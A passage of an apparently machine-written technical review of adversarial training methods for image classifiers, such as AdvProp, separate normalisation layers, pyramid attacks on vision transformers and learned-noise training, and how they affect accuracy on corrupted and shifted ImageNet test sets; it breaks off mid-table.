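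| B3 | 81.7% → 81.9% | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9% → 18.0% | 17.8% → 21.4% |
| B5 | 83.7% → 84.3% | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4% → 34.4% | 20.8% → 24.4% |
| B7 | 84.5% → 85.2% | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7% → 44.7% | 21.8% → 26.6% |

The ordinary networks already train with AutoAugment, the mixture of image transformations that helped with nearly every corruption on CIFAR-10, so these gains are in addition to any from AutoAugment.

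Higher clean accuracy explains some of AdvProp's gains. Between the ordinary B5 and the ordinary B7, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points, mCE falls by 2.9, and accuracy rises by 8.3 points on ImageNet-A and 1.0 on stylised images. AdvProp raises B7's clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On the same trend, mCE should fall by about 2.5 points, and accuracy should rise by about 7.3 points on ImageNet-A and 0.9 on stylised images. In fact, mCE fell by 6.5 points, and accuracy rose by 7.0 on ImageNet-A and 4.8 on stylised images. The trend rests on very few networks, but AdvProp appears to add effective robustness on corrupted and stylised images and little or none on ImageNet-A.

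The results for the larger networks are harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues tested every network on corrupted and stylised images of 224 by 224 pixels, while B7 is designed for 600 by 600. This mismatch may be why the ordinary B5 has a worse mCE than the smaller B4, at 62.3 against 60.7. Some of AdvProp's benefit could come from better tolerance of small images, and none of the experiments rules this out.

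### Larger networks can use larger radii

The best radius for clean accuracy depended on the size of the network.

| ImageNet accuracy | B0 | B3 | B5 | B7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 77.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| AdvProp, 1/255 | 77.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| AdvProp, 2/255 | 77.4% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| AdvProp, 3/255 | 77.3% | 81.9% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp, 4/255 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

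B0 did best at 1/255, and at 4/255 its accuracy fell below what it achieved with ordinary training. B7 did slightly better at 3/255 and 4/255 than at the two smaller radii, and reached 85.3% at 6/255. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial examples as well as clean images. The half-point spread for B0 is reasonably convincing, but the differences for the larger networks are small enough to be due to chance, and B5 shows none. The attack also took more steps at larger radii, one at 1/255 and five at 4/255, so the table doesn't show the effect of radius alone.

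A setting that is best for clean accuracy may not be best for shifted images. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, trained a ResNet-50 with attacks of one and five steps:

| Training of a ResNet-50 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 58.5 | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 77.5% | 54.3 | 39.5% | 8.6% |
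| AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0% | 52.0 | 42.3% | 12.0% |

The stronger attack gave lower clean accuracy but better results on all three shifted test sets. (Mei and colleagues call their ImageNet-C figures mCE, but 58.5 is far below the 74.8 that Xie and colleagues give for an ordinary ResNet-50. The figures look like plain average error rates, since Rusak and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 was wrong on 60.8% of corrupted images.)

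### How much the separate layers contribute

AdvProp both adds adversarial images to the training data and uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. Xie and colleagues also trained networks on the same mixture of images with one shared set of normalisation layers, using a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Training of EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
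| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 84.5% | 59.4 | 37.7% | 21.8% |
| Mixture, shared layers | 85.1% | 56.0 | 40.4% | 25.1% |
| Mixture, separate layers (AdvProp) | 85.2% | 52.9 | 44.7% | 26.6% |

For B7, the mixture alone accounts for 3.4 points of the 6.5-point improvement in mCE, and separating the layers accounts for the other 3.1. Most of the gain on stylised images comes from the mixture, while most of the gain on ImageNet-A comes from the separation. For B6, the mixture accounts for 4.8 points of the 7.0-point improvement in mCE.

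Smaller networks benefit more from the separate layers. With shared layers, B0 was 0.9 points less accurate on clean images than with AdvProp at the same radius, and about a point less accurate than with ordinary training. For B7, the gap between shared layers and AdvProp was only 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues didn't try shared layers at 1/255, the radius that worked best for B0, so B0's gap might have been smaller with that weaker attack.

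ResNets fared worse. Training on the mixture with shared layers lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50, 1.8 for ResNet-101, 2.0 for ResNet-152 and 1.4 for ResNet-200. AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the same four networks. Even the deepest ResNet lost accuracy with shared layers, so size isn't the only factor. Xie and colleagues suggest that architecture also matters. The ResNets also followed an older training recipe than the EfficientNets, which could matter as much.

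Earlier ImageNet studies, including the one that introduced adversarial logit pairing, used a radius of 16/255 and Inception or ResNet models, and always found that adversarial examples reduced clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues changed both the radius and the network, and their ResNet results show that reducing the radius to 4/255 wasn't enough by itself. The radius still matters for a large EfficientNet, since raising it from 4/255 to 6/255 lowered B7's clean accuracy from 85.1% to 85.0% with shared layers and raised it from 85.2% to 85.3% with separate ones.

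### Whether the feature statistics really differ

The case for separate normalization layers assumed that clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances inside a network. Xie and Yuille (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale*, tested this on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 16/255. When trained on both clean and adversarial images with shared layers, the network was 20.9% accurate under a 2,000-step attack, compared with 39.2% for a network trained only on adversarial images. Separate layers raised the accuracy under attack to 38.3% when the adversarial layers were used. With the clean layers, accuracy on clean images was 79.3%, slightly above ordinary training. In a sample of 20 channels, the running means and variances clearly differed between the two sets of layers.

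They also found that adversarial training produced filters that worked on clean images. They took a network trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean ones, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. Retraining just the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images gave no robustness.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a similar difference in statistics between two ResNet-26 networks, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially. But separately trained networks have different filters, which could produce different statistics even from identical images.

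*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a related flaw in Xie and Yuille's comparison. The two paths share filters but have different scales and offsets, which alter the values that reach every later layer. When Zhang and colleagues sent clean images through the adversarial path, the statistics nearly matched those of adversarial images in the same path. In a network trained on clean images, adversarial perturbations at 16/255 changed the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. But the noise lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero.

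They then separated the statistics ($\mu$ and $\sigma$) and the learned parameters ($\gamma$ and $\beta$) one at a time. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| What the two paths have separately | Clean accuracy, clean path | Accuracy under AutoAttack, adversarial path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88.06% | 7.03% |
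| Statistics | 89.22% | 42.96% |
| Scale and offset | 94.74% | 44.63% |
| Both | 94.91% | 46.19% |

Separate scales and offsets produce nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy, while separate statistics produce about one point. Either change restores most of the robustness at this radius. At 16/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 23.43% with separate scales and offsets, but only 10.64% with separate statistics.

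Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network has two conflicting tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, and needs some separate parameters for each. For example, the scale multiplies a channel's output, so the clean path can make full use of a channel that detects faint texture while the adversarial path turns it down. Giving the two kinds of image separate final classifiers instead of separate normalisation layers had a similar effect but gave less robustness. These experiments didn't include corrupted images, so they explain AdvProp's clean accuracy better than its results on ImageNet-C.

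### Networks without batch normalisation

If mixed statistics were the whole problem, networks that normalise each image by itself shouldn't have it. Xie and Yuille reported some support for this when they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes statistics within a single image. A network trained on the mixture then reached 39.0% under attack without separate layers. But Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, found that robustness collapsed with shared group normalisation. They attribute the disagreement to their stronger attack. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255, separate scales and offsets fixed the problem for every type of normalisation they tried, including batch normalisation with shared statistics.

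Their main experiments used a vision transformer, ViT-B16, which has no batch normalisation. Ordinary training gave 82.64% accuracy on ImageNet. Training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images at 4/255, with all parameters shared, gave 82.37%. They then gave each kind of image its own classification token, a learned vector that the transformer processes alongside the image patches. This added 768 parameters to 86 million and raised clean accuracy to 83.56%. Separating all the normalisation scales and offsets added about fifty times as many parameters and gave 83.63%.

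Blending the two tokens gives a single network partway between the clean and adversarial settings. The next table compares the blend that did best on shifted images, about 90% clean token, with ordinary training and with training on adversarial images alone. In this table, ImageNet-C figures are average accuracy.

| Training of ViT-B16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
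| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 64.45% | 28.03% | 47.94% | 34.43% |
| Adversarial only, 4/255 | 76.88% | 55.44% | 12.35% | 55.76% | 40.11% |
| Mixture, blended tokens | 83.69% | 70.07% | 38.23% | 54.74% | 41.17% |

Training only on adversarial images lowered performance on corrupted images by nine points, similar to the ten-point losses that Rusak and colleagues found in ready-made robust models. Training with clean images as well and a second token, at the same radius and with the same architecture, improved performance by 5.6 points. So a radius of 4/255 isn't inherently too large for ImageNet, and the harm depends on how the adversarial images are used in training.

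Rebuffi and colleagues chose the blend using these same test sets, which makes its results look somewhat better than they should. They also don't report results on shifted images for the fully shared mixture, so we can't tell from the table how much the second token helps on those images. A transformer can improve without separate parameters if the perturbations have a different structure, as the next section describes.

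### Why separate layers hardly mattered on CIFAR-10-C

Kireev and colleagues found that AdvProp had almost no advantage over ordinary L-infinity training at 1/255 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 82.9% accuracy against 82.7%. AdvProp had higher accuracy on clean images, at 94.7% against 93.3%.

This comparison used a different baseline from the one on EfficientNets. Kireev and colleagues' ordinary run used only adversarial images, at the radius that worked best for it, while Xie and colleagues' shared-layer run used an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, an equal mixture with shared layers did worse than adversarial images alone, so AdvProp's lead over a baseline like Xie and colleagues' would have been larger than 0.2 points.

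The smaller radius probably explains part of the remaining difference. At 1/255, a network is less likely to treat clean and adversarial images differently. Xie and Yuille noticed that shared layers stopped harming robustness on ImageNet when they reduced the radius from 16/255 to 8/255. They also noticed that other researchers had avoided the problem on smaller datasets.

Based on network size alone, we would expect the opposite. On clean images, small EfficientNets benefited most from separate layers, so the small ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 experiments should have needed them more than B7 did.

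The size of the images or the dataset could also matter. On ImageNet-100, the best L-infinity training without separate layers raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images by 0.2 points. On full ImageNet, AdvProp with a one-step attack lowered a ResNet-50's error by 4.2 points. The gap is big for two weak attacks, which suggests that clean images, separate layers or both become more useful on large photographs. But the two experiments differ in network, number of classes and training recipe. Kireev and colleagues didn't run AdvProp on ImageNet-100, which would have been a much more direct test.

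### The cost, and Fast AdvProp

AdvProp with a five-step attack takes seven times as much compute as ordinary training, because each image needs five passes through the network to build its adversarial version, one to train on that version and one to train on the clean original. Mei and colleagues tried training for a seventh as long, 15 epochs (passes through the dataset) instead of 105. Their ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 66.8%, almost ten points below ordinary training, and its results on corrupted images were also worse.

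Fast AdvProp cuts the cost in four ways:

- The attack takes one step, at a radius of 1/255.
- Only a fifth of the images in each batch become adversarial, and the rest stay clean.
- The pass that computes the attack also updates the network's weights, so no computation goes to waste.
- Training stops after 87 epochs to pay for the remaining extra work.

Reusing the attack's computation made training accuracy higher on adversarial images (88.0%) than on clean ones (73.3%), although adversarial images should be harder. The network was attacking and training on the same batch, and batch statistics carried label information from one pass to the next. Mei and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the adversarial images between processors before the second pass.

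Using the same amount of compute as ordinary training, Fast AdvProp raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered its ImageNet-C error by 2.1 and raised its accuracy on renditions by 1.9. The last two gains are about a third of those from full AdvProp. On stylised images, Fast AdvProp gained only 0.5 points, compared with 4.2 for full AdvProp. The larger ResNet-152 improved by 2.5 points on corrupted images, 1.5 on renditions and 1.9 on stylised images. Mei and colleagues used separate normalisation layers throughout because they assumed these were essential, so their results don't test that assumption.

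They also tried Fast AdvProp with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup alone had an ImageNet-C error of 53.4 after 180 epochs of training. Full AdvProp's error was only slightly lower, at 52.0, and it took about four times as much computation. Adding Fast AdvProp to Mixup lowered the error to 52.2. At least for a ResNet-50, then, Mixup provides much of AdvProp's accuracy advantage over ordinary training when the test images are corrupted, with less computation.

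## Pyramid adversarial training of vision transformers

AdvProp relies on separate batch normalisation layers, which vision transformers lack. *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, 2021) changes the attack instead. The pyramid attack perturbs an image at three scales at once, with large changes to whole regions and small changes to single pixels. Training on clean images and attacked copies made a standard transformer, ViT-B/16, more accurate on ImageNet and on all seven shifted test sets in the paper.

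### A small radius that permits a large change

A pixel attack with a large radius can erase the object in a photograph, and a network gains nothing from learning to label what is left. Turning up the brightness also moves an image a long way in L2 distance, but the object stays visible. The pyramid attack therefore allows large changes only where many neighbouring pixels share them:

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x+\sum_{s\in\{32,16,1\}} m_s\,\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

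$s$ is the side of a square tile in pixels. All pixels in a tile share one value of $\delta_s$ for each colour channel. The inner clip keeps that value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon=6/255$ at every scale, and the multiplier $m_s$ then enlarges it. The outer clip keeps the image within the valid pixel range. For a 224 by 224 colour image, these settings give the following limits.

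| Tile | Values the attack chooses | Multiplier | Largest shift | Largest L2 size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 by 32 | 147 | 20 | 120/255 | 183 |
| 16 by 16 | 588 | 10 | 60/255 | 91 |
| Single pixel | 150,528 | 1 | 6/255 | 9 |
| All three together | 151,263 | | 186/255 | 283 |

With a radius of 6/255, the three layers together can move a pixel through almost three quarters of the brightness range. The perturbation's maximum L2 norm is about 46 times that of a pixel attack at 4/255. The real maximum is lower because pixel values must stay within the valid range. A mid-grey pixel, for example, can't move more than about 128 steps in either direction.

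Suppose the coarse layer adds 120 to a tile, the middle layer subtracts 30 and the fine layer adds 6 to one pixel. A pixel value of 100 becomes 196. A neighbour in the same small tile that started at 90 ends between 174 and 186, depending on its own fine-layer change, so it is still darker. The region's brightness has changed drastically, but most of the detail inside it remains.

### Random target labels and matched dropout

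Herrmann and colleagues add the loss on the clean image to a weighted loss on the attacked copy, as in the mixed objective described earlier, but they compute the attack differently. Ordinary PGD raises the loss for the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label and can reveal it. Their transformers learned to recognise the perturbation and did better on attacked images than on clean ones. To prevent this, the researchers pick a random label for each image and use PGD to push the network towards it, so the attack never uses the correct label.

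Herrmann and colleagues also changed how they applied two standard regularisers, dropout and stochastic depth. During training, dropout switches off random activations and stochastic depth skips random layers, each with a probability of 10% here. Researchers usually turn both off for the adversarial copies, so clean images update only part of the network at each step, while adversarial images update the full network used at test time. Herrmann and colleagues suspected that this favours the adversarial task at the expense of the clean one. Their "matched" version uses the same random pattern to generate the attack and to train on both the adversarial copy and the clean original.

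### Results on ViT-B/16

The baseline already trains with RandAugment, a random mixture of image transformations similar to AutoAugment. The pixel attack takes five steps of 1/255 within a radius of 4/255. Both attacks use random targets and matched dropout.

| Training of ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79.92% | 52.46 | 17.48% | 38.24% | 11.02% |
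| Random pixel noise | 79.72% | 52.83 | 17.81% | 39.01% | 12.11% |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06% | 52.49 | 19.15% | 39.78% | 11.64% |
| Pixel attack | 80.42% | 47.68 | 19.15% | 45.39% | 18.28% |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71% | 44.99 | 22.99% | 47.66% | 19.14% |

The plain pixel attack accounts for most of the improvement on corrupted images, renditions and stylised images. It lowers the mCE by 4.8 points, and the pyramid lowers it by another 2.7. On clean images the pyramid contributes more, adding 1.3 points to the half a point gained from the pixel attack.

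Tests of the separate layers fit this pattern. An attack restricted to 16 by 16 tiles gave 81.20% clean accuracy, better than the pixel attack, but a worse mCE of 50.30. Combining the two attacks gave 81.65% clean accuracy and an mCE of 45.27, both better than either attack alone. Adding the coarsest layer barely improved these results, and a fourth layer didn't help consistently.

Higher clean accuracy explains some of pyramid training's gain on shifted images. From a plain ViT-B/16 to the RandAugment baseline, clean accuracy rises by 7.1 points, and accuracy on the other test sets rises with it. If that trend held, pyramid training's 1.8-point gain in clean accuracy would raise accuracy by about 3.0 points on ObjectNet, 2.8 on renditions and 1.2 on stylised images, and lower the mCE by about 5.5. The actual gains were 3.6, 9.4 and 8.1 points, and the mCE fell by 7.5. Pyramid training therefore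 seems to add a lot of effective robustness on renditions and stylised images, some on corruptions and little on ObjectNet's household photographs. The trend is rough, because RandAugment itself may affect robustness.

Without matched dropout, pyramid training lowered clean accuracy to 79.43% and raised the mCE to 54.70 compared with ordinary training, but it also raised accuracy on renditions to 52.34%. Rebuffi and colleagues' transformer showed the same pattern when they trained it only on adversarial images. The perturbation limits were the same with and without matched dropout, so the balance between clean and adversarial training determined whether corruption robustness improved or got worse.

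Matching also mattered for the pixel attack, which raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points with matching and lowered it by 0.6 points without. A transformer can therefore benefit from ordinary pixel attacks at 4/255 when all its parameters are shared, although Rebuffi and colleagues' shared transformer lost 0.3 points.

The paper's best published scores are better than those in the table, with an mCE of 41.42 and 53.92% on renditions, both without extra training data. But the researchers chose the preprocessing, fine-tuning and dropout separately for each test set to get these scores, so the table is a fairer guide to what one network can do.

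### What the random-noise controls rule out

Neither kind of random noise improved the mCE. Random pyramid noise gained 1.5 points on renditions, compared with 9.4 for the pyramid attack. The pattern persisted after fine-tuning on clean images at 384 by 384 pixels. The mCE was 58.19 for networks first trained without noise, 57.31 for those trained with random pyramid noise, and 47.76 for those trained with pyramid attacks. Varied colours and brightness aren't enough to produce the gains, so the direction of the perturbation must matter.

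However, the random pixel noise is a weak baseline. For an image this large, a worst-case change moves the linear unit described earlier about 390 times as far as a random change of the same size. Random noise no larger than an attack at 4/255 hardly disturbs the network, so a fairer comparison would use much stronger noise.

Random noise beat adversarial training on ImageNet-100 when Kireev and colleagues searched for the best noise level. Herrmann and colleagues compared each attack with one random version and didn't search over noise strength, so their comparison doesn't rule out a similar result for transformers. Tuned noise might reproduce only part of the benefit of adversarial training, though, since the transformer that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on noise hardly improved on blurred images.

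The random pyramid is a more informative control. Its coarsest layer has only 147 values, for which the same ratio is about 12. If that layer used the attack's limits, its noise could visibly recolour whole regions, yet training with the random pyramid didn't change the mCE. A different strength might work better, but the noise wasn't too faint to have an effect.

### Larger pixel attacks

A pyramid attack changes an image much more than a pixel attack does, so its advantage might come only from the size of the change. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by strengthening the pixel attack. Clean accuracy eventually fell as they raised the radius or the number of steps, and results on ImageNet-C also got worse once the perturbations passed a certain L2 size. Pyramid training kept improving up to much larger L2 sizes, where it performed best.

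Therefore, neither the L-infinity radius nor the L2 size of a perturbation is enough by itself to predict whether training on it will help. Perturbations large enough to ruin training when each pixel can change independently can help when all the pixels in a tile change together.

The pixel attack also concentrated its energy at lower spatial frequencies than random pixel noise, and the pyramid attack's energy was at even lower frequencies. When the researchers repeated Yin and colleagues' test with filtered noise, the pyramid-trained network withstood low-frequency noise better than the pixel-trained one. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were weak against such noise, but the earlier experiment with fog-like noise showed that resisting it doesn't guarantee accuracy in fog.

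### Other networks and weaker augmentation

The pyramid attack's advantage over the pixel attack depends on the architecture. Herrmann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with AdvProp's separate normalisation layers, an MLP-Mixer, which processes patches without attention, and a Discrete ViT, which adds a discrete code for each patch. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then mCE.

| Network | Ordinary | Pixel attack | Pyramid attack |
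| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.70%, 74.90 | 77.37%, 66.88 | 77.48%, 66.77 |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.27%, 58.50 | 77.17%, 57.68 | 79.29%, 52.88 |
| Discrete ViT | 79.88%, 49.43 | 80.08%, 48.93 | 80.43%, 47.30 |

For the ResNet, almost all of the gain comes from the pixel attack. The MLP-Mixer gains on clean images only with the pyramid structure. One possible reason is that the attack's 16-pixel tiles are the same size as the patches the MLP-Mixer processes, but the Discrete ViT also processes patches and gained much less.

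The amount of ordinary augmentation also matters, at least for small networks. The pixel attack raised the clean accuracy of ViT-Ti/16, a much smaller transformer, from 63.58% to 64.66% with weak RandAugment, but lowered it from 64.27% to 62.78% with stronger RandAugment. Pyramid training raised clean accuracy in both cases, by 1.9 and 1.3 points. Its gains on shifted images also shrank with stronger augmentation, from 4.9 to 3.4 points of mCE and from 5.5 to 3.9 points on renditions. The best augmentation setting for ordinary training can therefore be too strong once adversarial examples are added, and comparing ordinary and adversarial training at that setting understates the attack's potential benefit.

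### One pattern for every image

As with AdvProp, a five-step attack makes training about seven times as expensive. Simply training the ordinary ViT-B/16 for longer doesn't improve it, according to Herrmann and colleagues, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain their gains. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, looked for a cheaper attack. They kept the three scales and multipliers but learned a single perturbation for the whole dataset:

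$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

The maximum is now outside the average, so $\delta$ is a universal perturbation, like those used to train the AlexNet described earlier. Computing it takes almost no extra computation, because the backward pass that updates the network also gives the gradient for the shared pattern, which moves one small step per batch. Training still takes about twice as long as usual, because the network processes a clean and a perturbed copy of every image.

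Chiang and colleagues tested both versions on ViT-S/16, a transformer about a quarter the size of ViT-B/16. Weak augmentation means crops and flips, and strong augmentation adds RandAugment and Mixup. The per-image attacks use a radius of 6/255. The results on shifted images are for strong augmentation.

| Training of ViT-S/16 | Clean, weak | Clean, strong | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | Hours |
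| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 72.90% | 79.85% | 42.18 | 33.65% | 12.7 |
| Pyramid, 1 step | 73.52% | 79.46% | 40.39 | 35.34% | 36.5 |
| Pyramid, 3 steps | 74.68% | 80.19% | 38.91 | 37.75% | 61.8 |
| Pyramid, 4 steps | 74.80% | 80.04% | 39.22 | 38.40% | 75.4 |
| Pyramid, 5 steps | 74.18% | 80.10% | 38.84 | 38.63% | 88.9 |
| Shared pattern, 8/255 | 74.57% | 80.28% | 41.02 | 35.45% | 26.6 |
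| Shared pattern, 12/255 | not reported | 80.04% | 40.37 | 37.05% | 26.6 |

The per-image attack raised clean accuracy by up to 1.9 points with weak augmentation, but with strong augmentation the best gain was about 0.35 points, and the one-step attack lowered accuracy. Strong augmentation alone raised accuracy by seven points, so it seems to provide most of the benefit that the adversarial images have on clean data.

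On shifted images the benefit survived strong augmentation. The five-step attack reduced the ImageNet-C error by 3.3 points and raised accuracy on renditions by 5.0, even though clean accuracy hardly moved. (The paper calls its ImageNet-C figures mCE, but they look like plain error rates. Herrmann and colleagues' baseline has nearly the same clean accuracy and an mCE ten points higher.)

The shared pattern did as well as the per-image attack on clean images and took less than a third of the five-step version's training time. It helped less on shifted images, achieving about a third of the five-step attack's gains on corrupted images and renditions at a radius of 8/255, and between half and two thirds at 12/255. The best radius for clean accuracy was not the best for shifted images.

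With the shared pattern, clean accuracy stayed between 79.89% and 80.28% for radii from 2/255 to 12/255. Removing the clean loss lowered it to 78.08%, so for this method, keeping clean images in training matters much more than the exact radius. A shared pattern without the pyramid structure was slightly worse than ordinary training at every radius reported, by 0.04 to 0.21 points. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but they are all in the same direction.

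Chiang and colleagues chose their settings without a separate validation set. To check their choice of radius, they also tested the radii on ImageNet-V2, where 8/255 was again best. Their ordinary network scored 79.81% there, almost the same as on ImageNet, whereas Herrmann and colleagues' baseline dropped by 12 points. Chiang and colleagues may therefore have used an easier version of ImageNet-V2, which would make the check less independent.

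### Why the two studies report different gains

Pyramid training added 1.8 points for Herrmann and colleagues but only about 0.3 for Chiang and colleagues, although both strongly augmented baselines start from about 79.9%. Chiang and colleagues used a smaller network, which may have less capacity to learn from adversarial images, and their augmentation included Mixup. Their listed settings include neither dropout nor stochastic depth. Matching these between clean and adversarial copies raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points for Herrmann and colleagues, but a network that uses neither has no mismatch to correct.

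The comparison between weak and strong augmentation is more reliable because it comes from one study, with the same network and attack. It shows that the clean gain depends heavily on the baseline. It can't show whether the gain on corrupted images does too, because Chiang and colleagues report those results only for strong augmentation. The ViT-Ti/16 results suggest that gains on corrupted images also shrink, but by less.

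It is also unclear why pyramid training helps. Chiang and colleagues examined how sharply the loss rises when the trained weights change, because flatter minima often generalise better. Per-image pyramid training led to sharper minima than ordinary training, and the shared pattern made no visible difference, so flatness doesn't explain the improvement. Attention maps are inconclusive too. The pyramid-trained network spreads its attention more evenly than an ordinary one in Herrmann and colleagues' images, but its attention is sparse in Chiang and colleagues' images.

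### Heavily pretrained transformers

Most current vision transformers are pretrained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Herrmann and colleagues tested a moderate version of this by pretraining ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet comes, and then fine-tuning on clean ImageNet images. Pyramid attacks during pretraining raised clean accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35%, lowered the mCE from 46.69 to 40.85 and raised accuracy on renditions from 51.26% to 56.15%. The gains on clean images and renditions are about half as large as without the extra data, but most of the gain on corruptions remains. Image resolution also differed between the two settings, so the extra data may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

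Web-scale pretraining has a much larger effect than pyramid training on some of these test sets. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 from CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The resulting model reached 81.9% on ImageNet, almost the same as Herrmann and colleagues' pyramid-trained network, but it scored 79.1% on renditions, compared with 47.66%, and 52.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 22.99%. Captioned web images probably include many drawings and paintings, so renditions may no longer be a real distribution shift for such a model.

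*DINOv3* (2025) reports still higher scores for a seven-billion-parameter transformer trained on images without labels. With only a linear classifier trained on top, it reached 91.1% on ImageNet-R and 79.0% on ObjectNet, and its ImageNet-C error was 19.6. A method that adds five points to a 51% baseline on ImageNet-R may not add as much to a model that already scores 91%.

Adversarial training can also damage what a model learned in pretraining. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares a larger CLIP transformer with versions of it that were briefly fine-tuned on ImageNet with adversarial attacks. The attacks changed pixels independently, without a pyramid. The fine-tuning methods were TeCoA, which uses class labels, and FARE, which tries to keep the network's original image features.

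| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75.5% | 70.8% | 87.8% | 68.9% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 80.1% | 47.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 74.4% | 39.6% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 85.5% | 53.4% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 80.2% | 43.9% |

The smaller radius did less harm with both methods, but even at 2/255, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by at least 30 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted to ImageNet. Some of the loss could come from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset rather than from the attack, and separating the two would require a version fine-tuned on clean ImageNet images. The narrow dataset can't explain the difference between radii, since only the attack changed.

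They then trained a CLIP model adversarially from scratch on about a billion captioned web images, with a budget of 4/255 for most of training and 8/255 at the end. It scored 91.3% on renditions and 63.3% on ObjectNet, close to or above ordinary CLIP models, but only 46.1% on ImageNet-A, far below the original CLIP's 70.8%. So with enough varied data, a model trained with a security budget can still be accurate on some shifted images. But this model was larger than the ordinary CLIP models and trained on different data, and the comparison included no model of the same size trained on clean copies of the same images, so the scores don't show whether the attacks helped or hurt.

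## Training against learned noise and learned corruptions

The pyramid attack can change an image far more than a pixel attack can because it makes neighbouring pixels change together. Two other methods restrict the kind of change even more and its size even less. In adversarial noise training (ANT), the adversary chooses a noise distribution but not the noise added to each image. In AdversarialAugment (AdA), the adversary chooses the weights of a network that outputs an altered version of the image. ANT's perturbations have an L2 norm about 22 times the largest that a pixel attack at 4/255 can produce, and AdA sets no norm limit on the pixel changes. Both methods should fail if training needs a small radius to improve accuracy on corrupted images.

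### A generator that learns harmful noise

Rusak and colleagues developed ANT after finding that ready-made robust models did badly on ImageNet-C. A small generator network $g_\phi$ turns random numbers $z$ into noise, and the classifier trains against it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,I)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big],\qquad \delta=g_\phi(z),\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\varepsilon$$

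The maximum is over the generator's weights $\phi$, outside the average over images, so the generator must learn noise that does harm on average. It consists of four layers of 1 by 1 convolutions, which compute each pixel's noise from that pixel's random numbers alone, so it can't produce a pattern across the image. With only 983 weights, it can still learn whether rare large spikes do more damage than frequent moderate changes.

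The noise always has an L2 size of 135, the average size of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 after clipping to the valid pixel range.

Training starts from an ordinary ResNet-50 and alternates between updating the generator and updating the classifier. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to their noise. The generator restarts from scratch three times per epoch because it can get stuck on a single kind of noise.

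The learned noise is more harmful than Gaussian noise of the same length. The median length needed to make an ordinary ResNet-50 fail was 39 for Gaussian noise and about 16 for learned noise. After ANT, the medians rose to 137 for Gaussian noise and 95 for learned noise.

### Comparison with tuned Gaussian noise

Rusak and colleagues also fine-tuned the same network on plain Gaussian noise, again with half of each batch clean, and searched for the best standard deviation.

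| Training of a ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noises |
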